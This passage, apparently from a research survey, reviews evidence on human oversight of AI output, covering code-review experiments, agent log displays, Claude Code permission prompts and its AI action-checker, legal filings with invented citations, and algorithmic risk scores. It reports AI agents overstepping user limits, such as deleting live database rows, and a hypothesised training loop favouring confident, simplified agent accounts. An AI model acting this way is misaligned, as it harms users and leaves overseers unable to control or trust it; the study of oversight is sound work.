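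Participants took 10.8 minutes on average for tasks in which they recognised the defect, and 5.8 minutes for tasks in which they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have found the other defects. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured diligence by keystrokes could therefore rate the better reviewers lower.

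After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had worked, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of them addressed a relevant risk, and participants were better at recognising what the results meant. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that one task with correct code makes reviewers relax.

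The functions in the experiment were short, the defects were planted, and the code was initially wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. In a real project, defects would be rarer and the code much longer, which would probably make the defects harder to find. But some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

### What different displays of an agent's steps do

If reviewers miss errors because they cannot see what the agent did, a better display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. Its standard display lists the agent's plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

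In the first study, people supervised the agent while it ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many checked it only if the result seemed odd.

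The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. The flowchart showed the main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. The specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had reported meeting.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
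|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because it shows that the agent visited the right page but not that it misread the price there. The specification display directs attention to the requirements the answer must meet. But each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the differences between displays. Participants were also thinking aloud while they were timed.

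The third study was a fairer comparison. The researchers combined the specification with the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report:

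| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught no more errors than before and were more confident when they missed one. The group was so small that chance could explain the time saved, and the rise in confidence was barely statistically significant.

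The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. A display like this makes the agent's claims easier to read without providing independent evidence. Participants could search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

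### Tests and security in AI-written code

Since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often failed to think of the right test, an organisation might have an AI write the tests, but someone then has to judge whether they are right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports how well 86 Python programmers did this. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is false. Participants saw a working function with an AI-written assertion about it and decided whether the assertion was right.

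Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. By the formula given earlier, reviewing at these rates would be better than accepting every assertion only if the AI got more than about 35% of them wrong. The hardest example involved a function that lists the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion failed to remove duplicates, so it would have raised an error when the function was working properly. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the mistake.

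Plain-English explanations did not help reviewers overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, reviewers were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with none. The new interface for Magentic-UI likewise made reviewers more confident without helping them find errors.

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten programmers to think aloud. The programmers mostly looked for counterexamples to an assertion after they had begun to suspect it, usually to confirm the suspicion. This is a poor way to find silent defects, because they arouse no suspicion. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models make fewer mistakes, but the experiment measured how well people recognise a mistake when there is one.

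Security flaws are often silent defects too, because insecure software can do everything its user expects. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to connect a program securely to a server and to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Each developer used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for only one of the two tasks. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security.

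Copilot doubled the number of working solutions to the Gmail task, from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22, but no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. None of the server connections checked that the security certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another server could have intercepted the traffic. Three developers said their solution was insecure after working with Copilot, compared with eight after working without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

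The experiment shows that skilled people can test a program, see it work and remain unaware of a serious flaw. It doesn't show that Copilot caused the flaws, since most of them also appeared in the code written without it. It also doesn't measure how often code reviewers catch flaws, because these developers wrote code with an AI's help instead of reviewing a finished change.

The researchers later asked Copilot to improve the security of the code in 38 saved sessions. It fixed 13 of 14 insecure choices of connection protocol but only 42% of the missing server checks, and it overlooked several flaws in the Gmail task entirely. An AI reviewer can therefore help with some flaws, but a developer who assumes it caught everything would still ship the others.

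Developers may also leave security to the review stage. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed professional developers and watched them code with an AI assistant. None mentioned security requirements in their first instruction to the assistant, not even those who had just described the relevant risk in the interview. They then had to catch problems during review that a more careful instruction might have prevented.

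Telling reviewers that an AI helped write the code may not make them more critical. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI did not detectably change their ratings of the code, although they rated the same code lower when its author had a junior job title. The engineers were used to AI, and some may have overlooked the note. The experiment did not measure how many bugs they found.

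### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now build and use agents undermines the oversight meant to make them safe. Their four-step argument draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment, and the experiments above support some steps better than others.

Mitchell and colleagues start from the claim that people must supervise agents while they run, because agents can do harmful or irreversible things, advance testing cannot cover every sequence of actions, and checking only the final output misses errors. The experiments confirm that people miss many errors in finished work, but they do not show that watching the agent live is better. In the aquarium task, one participant happened to be watching at the right moment and discovered that the agent had assumed the family lived outside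 Washington state. For code not yet in use, a well-chosen test afterwards may take less effort and be more reliable than live supervision. The case for live supervision is much stronger when an agent can delete files or send money, but none of these experiments measured how well people stop such actions in time.

Live supervision requires more attention than people can give. Supervisors have to follow a fast stream of plans, actions and explanations, judge each request for approval and remember what the agent has already done. Eventually they stop reading what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Developers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when short of time. Approval rates in commercial products are more direct evidence of this habit than one-hour experiments.

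The Magentic-UI participants also complained of too much information. Overload is a real problem, but reviewers also need to know what could be wrong. People in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects even in short functions, and their catch rate rose during the session, whereas fatigue alone would have lowered it. Reducing the amount of material would not have helped someone who never thought of testing a refund.

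The argument's force comes from its third claim, that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills supervision requires, so overseers become worse at their job by doing it. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators in 1983. The experiments offer some support for the idea that skill matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Kaufman and Murali, however, found no link between experience and accuracy.

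Experiments lasting an hour or two cannot show whether AI use reduces that skill. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often used AI agents caught about as many defects as people who did not. This might suggest that heavy use does not quickly ruin a reviewer's judgement, but people who choose to use agents a lot may differ from others in many ways. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, but this does not show that they would catch fewer errors. A convincing test would follow similar reviewers for months, some working with agents and some without, and give both groups the same planted errors.

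Finally, Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour agents that produce confident, simplified accounts, which would make the next review even weaker. This loop remains a hypothesis, because none of these experiments involved training an agent on its reviewers' decisions. But the Magentic-UI study shows how a developer could be misled by measuring only speed and users' confidence. The new interface improved both without helping users catch more errors.

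Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should give the needs of human overseers the same priority as the agent's abilities. Their proposals include making reviewers record a judgement first, grouping related actions for approval, planting known errors and scheduling breaks. Critics might answer that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and the higher catch rate after feedback in *Looks Fine to Me* gives this some support. Mitchell and colleagues reply that an agent acts while a search engine only returns results, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Adaptation also depends on feedback, which reviewers at work seldom get.

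Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and logs necessary but doubt that they are enough to solve the problem. The results for Magentic-UI and for explained assertions support that doubt, but only for the particular displays tested. A tool that ran the refund test and showed the wrong total would give the reviewer much stronger evidence than a green tick.

A third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems come to do what people want more reliably. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a very capable agent will face users with conflicting needs and situations that nobody foresaw. Several Magentic-UI participants changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing partial results. Three noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day. One then wanted the average, another the highest price and the third weekend prices only, so an agent could do the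 arithmetic perfectly and still need to ask which calculation each person meant.

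## Records of human review in working systems

Organisations' own records can show how people review AI after months of routine work, which experiments lasting an hour or two cannot. These records cover thousands of decisions on real tasks, made under ordinary time pressure. But most contain only the reviewer's decision, with no evidence of whether it was right.

### What an approval log can show

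Suppose three teams each use an AI agent, and each team's log contains 1,000 approvals and 30 rejections. All three have an approval rate of 97%, but very different things could lie behind it:

| | Fairly good AI, careful reviewers | Weak AI, careless reviewers | Excellent AI, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 32 | 130 | 2 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 2 | 126 | 2 |
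| Catch rate | 94% | 3% | 0% |

The careless reviewers reject 30 proposals roughly at random. An independent checker has to examine a sample of the approved cases to find out whether a team resembles the first column or the second. In a random sample of 100 approvals, the checker would expect about 13 errors if the reviewers were careless and the AI weak, and would probably find none if the reviewers were careful.

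The same check could not distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones working with an excellent AI, because two errors get through in both cases. To tell them apart, the checker would also have to examine the rejections, which are all justified in the first column and all mistaken in the third. A manager might not mind careless reviewers while the AI is this good, but they would offer no protection if an update made the AI worse.

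### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published records from its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. The number of users was growing quickly, so the higher figure does not show that individual users became less careful.

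Most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic acknowledges this but still thinks many users click through by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The comparison is suggestive, but a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject a plan just to have it revised.

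The approval rate also excludes actions that users have let Claude take without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands (text commands that control a computer).

#### A planted dangerous command

To find out what human reviewers were missing, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

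The testers would have added very little to the automatic check, because they refused only six of the 116 commands that it missed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the automatic check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the two evidently tended to miss the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Still, the drop is what one would expect from the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

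The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, and might be more careful at home or at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would make auto mode the default. Even so, the test had a known number of errors, which the 97% figure lacks. These testers, at least, were willing to approve and caught very few of the errors.

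Records of real sessions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

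The automatic check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. An employee had refused these actions or they had come to light later, so the sample excludes any that nobody noticed. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It gave similar advice in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. On those plans, an AI now reviews routine actions unless the user chooses otherwise.

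#### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

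Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action (in the loop), while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs redirecting (on the loop).

More interruptions do not necessarily mean more caught errors. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in some of the rest the user had enough help to carry on alone. Part of the increase may also come from users switching off approval prompts, since they then have to interrupt to stop a bad step instead of refusing it.

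Counts of human interventions are easier to interpret alongside a measure of results. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably intervened less because there was less to correct. Without the success rate, the fall could equally have meant that they had stopped paying attention.

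### Who catches errors in a team of agents

A complete transcript contains much more than a list of approvals. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied one scientist and a team of Claude agents as they mapped how tiny rods pack together in a film. The three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory included more than 50 hours of active work. A lead agent gave tasks to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results.

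Afterwards, an AI audit went through every message to trace who had introduced each error, who first caught it and who fixed it:

| Who caught the error | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant who made it | 34 (39%) | 41 (25%) | 54 (38%) |
| The scientist, when someone else made it | 16 (18%) | 13 (8%) | 26 (18%) |
| The lead agent, when someone else made it | 16 (18%) | 40 (25%) | 32 (22%) |
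| A specialist agent, when someone else made it | 21 (24%) | 68 (42%) | 31 (22%) |
| All corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |

The scientist's 8% to 18% is a share of corrected errors only, so it doesn't measure how likely the scientist was to catch an error. The table omits errors that nobody noticed, and the agents may have corrected some mistakes before the scientist could see them. The scientist's share was low in the second session mostly because corrections by the specialist agents rose from 21 to 68. The lead agent could hold less of the conversation in its working memory in that session, which Luthra and colleagues suggest is one reason the specialists had to correct it so often.

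Over the three sessions, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but caught 55 of the 392 errors (14%), many of them by looking at the results. The agents usually diagnosed problems from code and logs, where a setting can look right even when it has no effect. In the third session, for example, the lead agent confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres. The scientist saw from a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and an agent then found and corrected the faulty code. The scientist also noticed, on another occasion, that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of packing.

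The agents also caught 19 of the 21 errors that the scientist introduced, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

The numbers are approximate. Human annotators who rechecked samples of the audit's reconstructions confirmed between 62% and 86% of them. Roughly a third or more of the corrections changed only a mistaken statement, not any code. The reviewer was a single scientist who directed the work throughout and knew what the measurements should look like. A reviewer who sees only the finished result, or who knows less about the subject, might catch far fewer errors.

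### Spanish police and the VioGén risk score

Public authorities have had people review automated recommendations for much longer. Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software calculates a risk level that largely determines how much protection the woman gets. The formula is simple by today's standards, but the officer is in much the same position as someone reviewing an AI's output.

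Accounts of VioGén often report that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, also gives the figure, but the audit had only limited data, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022). Spanish officials gave the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation The Star ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may have stayed the same over ten years because police behaviour was stable, or because people kept repeating one old measurement.

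Officers can only raise the risk score. Under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the Spanish interior ministry's current protocol, they may raise the risk level when they see signs of danger that the form does not cover. The provisions on changing the level do not mention lowering it, and AlgorithmWatch and The Markup also describe only increases under the older system. An officer who thought a score was too high would therefore have left it unchanged, and the log would have recorded it as accepted. Officers raised about one score in 20, but the 95% figure does not show that they agreed with the rest.

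About 8% of women with a VioGén score of "negligible" risk and 14% of those with a score of "low" risk reported being harmed again, according to interior ministry figures in The Star. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women assessed by the system, 55 of the women had received one of these two scores.

The scores did not guarantee safety, but they were probably better than chance. Of the 98 women killed, 55 had scores in the lower categories. If the scores had been worthless, the expected number would be about 83, since about 85% of women with active cases had scores that indicated little risk in November 2024, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The comparison is rough because the figures come from different periods and extra protection may have saved some women with high scores.

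None of these figures measures how well the officers reviewed the scores. When a woman with a low score was killed, the officer may have had no way to foresee it, or may have accepted the score despite a clear warning. Telling these cases apart would require finding out what each officer knew at the time.

Spain replaced the system with VioGén 2 in 2025, in what officials described as a long-planned update. The software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and the police have to enter more information. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad tells officers to compare accounts from the victim, the suspect, witnesses and documents, and to answer "don't know" as rarely as possible. The software also flags potentially lethal cases for the judge. These changes should improve the information used to calculate the score, but officers can still only override the score by raising it.

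### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided the independent check that VioGén's records lack. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score of 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. It marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one.

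The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong values, often zeros in place of real entries, which made some of the displayed scores too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown, using 11,802 reports on which staff had a free choice.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory and a modestly smaller share, 57%, of those marked by mistake, so they still followed the wrong label more often than not. However, most of the scoring errors were small, so many of the wrongly marked families probably had fairly high correct scores.

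Staff did much better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported these decisions. The county offered services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases that staff investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range. For cases that should have been marked as mandatory, the displayed score made little difference to staff's decisions, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

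De-Arteaga and colleagues consider two explanations particularly likely, although they could not test either. The staff still had the original call and the county's records, which the fault had not affected. If the tool read a family's history as zero, staff could open the file and see the real entry. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to read the records themselves. And they had some freedom to disagree with the tool, although rejecting a mandatory case required a supervisor's approval.

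Access to the right information cannot be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers in the experiment by Goulas and colleagues could see which answers were correct and still stayed close to a wrong mark. In Allegheny County, staff's experience of doing the job without a score may have protected against errors. If so, that protection could fade as new staff arrive who have always worked with one.

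How much human review helps also depends on the type of error. The fault lay between the records and the score, so staff could get around it by checking the records directly. That would not have helped if the records themselves had been wrong. Review in VioGén is less independent, because the officer who reviews the score also supplied the answers used to calculate it.

In this study, "wrong" means different from what the tool should have displayed, not a wrong prediction about a child. The result shows that staff could disregard faulty output, but not that they could predict better than a tool that was working properly. Staff also corrected individual cases without finding the cause of the malfunction. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted the fault if the tool had shown its inputs, though they might also have trusted that summary and stopped opening the files.

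### Security alerts and a backlog of flaws

Records of security work can also hide missed errors, because analysts may examine only the alerts that an AI flags as important. Suppose it sorts 10,000 alerts and passes 200 to analysts, who confirm 40 attacks and dismiss 160 false alarms. Their log would look like vigilant review because they rejected most of what the AI sent them, but it would leave out any attacks among the other 9,800 alerts. If 0.5% of those alerts were real, the AI discarded 49 attacks, more than the analysts found.

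An independent check of the discarded alerts would need a fairly large sample. A random sample of 200 would contain one real attack on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Planting known attacks among the incoming alerts would be quicker and would test the AI's sorting and the analysts' judgement separately.

People can also judge AI output well but be unable to act on it fast enough. Suppose an AI searches widely used software for security flaws and reports 4,600 to the software's maintainers. If they have fixed 200 after some months, 22 reported flaws remain for every one fixed.

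Such a backlog can build up even when maintainers are careful. For each flaw, a maintainer has to confirm that it is real, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else and release it. An AI that finds flaws faster does not shorten these steps, and users remain exposed to a correctly identified flaw until the repair reaches them.

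## Incidents in which an AI error passed human review

Reviewers' mistakes are easier to study in incidents than in approval logs, which rarely include the errors reviewers missed. In an incident, someone later found the error, and the record sometimes shows who handled the work before that. Some of the best records come from lawyers' use of AI, because a judge who finds an invented citation can order the lawyer to explain how it got there.

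### A corrected draft that never reached the court

In 2026 JMOR Properties asked a Florida appeals court to review an order cancelling a default, an entry against a party that fails to respond to a lawsuit in time. The petition cited a case that did not exist and real cases that did not support its argument. No lawyer appeared for the other side. The court dismissed the petition, listed many of the false citations and ordered JMOR's lawyer to explain them.

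*JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a decision of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, includes a lawyer's explanation for filing false citations. He said he normally had AI software do the research and write a first draft, then verified every citation and revised the text. He said he had done this in this case and removed all the false citations, but had made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's first draft. He said he would confirm that he had the right draft before filing in future.

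If this is true, the review caught the invented cases and the failure came afterwards, in version control, the procedures for ensuring that the approved version is the one used. Even a reviewer who caught every error would not have prevented it. The same thing could happen to Laura's insurance claim if the claims professional corrected the payout but the software paid the original sum. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, recommends tying each approval to a specific version so that any later change is visible.

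The court did not vouch for the lawyer's story, and it found another problem in the draft he said he had meant to file. Florida courts have held since at least 1979 that they cannot review such an order in this way, and that draft cited none of those decisions. If he did file the wrong version, that would explain how the invented cases reached the court after he had removed them, but his checking still missed the settled law that defeated the whole petition. The court referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

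A lawyer's description of a review is weak evidence that it took place. In a New York case, *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a lawyer wrote that she manually checked case names and citations against legal databases. The judge concluded that she obviously had not done so for two briefs containing fabricated citations, because any manual check would have exposed them immediately, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). The JMOR lawyer, by contrast, produced a second draft that the court could examine.

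Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented legislative text and attributed declarations to people who did not exist. The judge's court acknowledged that a law clerk had used generative AI and said that the original draft should never have entered the court record. It called the errors clerical. The appeal court disagreed, threw out a later order and sent the case to a different judge.

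### Errors that several people missed

Whole teams of lawyers have missed legal citations invented by AI. These are among the easiest AI errors to check, because a reviewer only has to look up the case.

In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the defendant's lawyers cited several nonexistent cases in a request to move a dispute to arbitration. The opposing lawyers had a strong interest in finding fault with the request but did not mention the invented cases. The court discovered them through its own research and asked both sides for an explanation. The order leaves open whether the opposing lawyers failed to look the cases up or looked and kept quiet.

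A colleague's review can also fail because the colleague does not know that AI was used. The law firm Buchalter's *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (2025) describes how this happened with a brief about legal fees that contained two invented cases. A senior associate had researched the brief in Westlaw, a legal database, then copied sections of his draft into Microsoft Copilot without telling anyone. Anyone who read the brief afterwards could still have looked up each case, but had no particular reason to suspect that any were invented.

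*Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a judge in a patent suit against Overstock.com sanctioned several lawyers for signing briefs that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authority. If each lawyer assumes that another has checked the citations, five lawyers may sign a brief that none of them has checked.

Even a specific warning may not lead reviewers to find all the errors. Plaintiff Magazine's *AI in the courts* reproduces an order against two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, that had filed a brief without checking its citations. After someone pointed out an error, they submitted a revised brief that was still defective. Correcting only the citations that someone else has flagged is much less work than checking them all, but it leaves other faulty citations in place.

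In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, which Hopkins describes, one side filed AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers detected the problem by checking outside the documents. They obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had neither prepared nor certified the filed transcripts. Rereading those transcripts more carefully would probably have achieved little, because the details that made them look trustworthy were also false.

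### How many invented citations courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases involving AI-invented material by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 cases so far and would end with about 200 at that pace. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and he thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

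Four months earlier, Langham (2026) had used the same database to describe a rapid acceleration in U.S. cases, from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026. The two descriptions are compatible, because a quarterly count can fall from its peak while the yearly total is still well above the previous year's.

National collections add detail, although they use different definitions. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports figures for Canada from the website Courtready, and Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, covers the UK:

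| Collection | Entries | Share involving people without a lawyer | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, worldwide | 2,334 by 23 November 2026 | Most | Court decisions about AI-invented material, including some where AI use was only alleged |
| Courtready, Canada | 284 by 4 November 2026 | 83% of decisions examined | Decisions that mention problematic AI use, 230 of them involving nonexistent decisions |
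| Lee, UK | 100 in October 2026 | 64% | Confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents |

The Canadian count is still rising. Courtready recorded 104 decisions in all of 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026.

Most of these cases are weak evidence about review inside organisations. A tenant who asks a chatbot for help and files its answer has no colleague to check it, and may not know how to look up a case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers among the more than 2,000 in Charlotin's database. The lawyers' cases are better evidence about professional review.

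The counts also miss many false citations. Charlotin tracks court decisions and does not try to cover every false citation in filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) points out that courts overlook some invented citations and notice others without mentioning them. Many rulings that do mention them never reach Westlaw, where researchers could find them. Most American state trial courts give only a result, without detailed written reasons.

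A falling count of invented cases may also conceal errors that are harder to find. An AI can cite a real case for a point the case does not make, rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned, or concede something unnecessarily. Hicks notes that free software can show whether a case exists, but that someone has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument. Recognising a damaging concession requires a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute. Better models and automatic citation checks could therefore eliminate most invented cases while reviewers still miss these other errors.

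### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system behind automated welfare penalties. The department had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the report had cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

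Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, drew attention to the error. The report attributed a book to one of his colleagues, but Rudge had never heard of it and it was outside the colleague's field. He readily noticed the error because he knew the subject. The footnote would have looked ordinary to a general reader.

Deloitte's staff could have searched for the sources before delivering the report, and officials could have done so before publishing it. The public account does not show whether anyone tried, so reviewers may have missed the false references, or nobody may have been assigned to check them. These faults need different remedies, since better training for reviewers would not help if no one looked at the footnotes.

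The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI tool. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong but did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced them. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Even if that is right, readers cannot check a claim against a source that does not exist, which matters in a report the government commissioned as independent assurance.

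### An estimate of 16.6 days

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home recovering from a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, covered her under Medicare Advantage, a program in which private companies provide publicly funded health insurance, mostly to older Americans. nH Predict, an algorithm from the company naviHealth, estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care. A reviewer recorded the estimate, and a medical director relied on it. On the 17th day the insurer stopped paying.

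*Denied by AI* (2023), an investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman for the health news site STAT, describes Walter's case. She lived alone, and her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision that she could go home "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of further care.

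Unlike an invented citation, the estimate was not obviously false. An algorithm that compares a patient with earlier ones could be right on average and badly wrong about Walter. Her notes contained the evidence that she needed longer, so the failure was in weighing that evidence against the estimate. Two people at the insurer were in a position to weigh the two, but the second added little protection if the first had already passed on the algorithm's figure as the expected length of stay.

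Managers can also discourage the disagreement that makes review useful. In a later STAT investigation, Ross and Herman reported that in 2023 naviHealth, by then part of UnitedHealth Group, set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's predictions. For an estimate of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. An employee who found good reasons to extend many patients' care would miss the target. The target cannot explain what happened to Walter, whose case came four years earlier and involved a different insurer.

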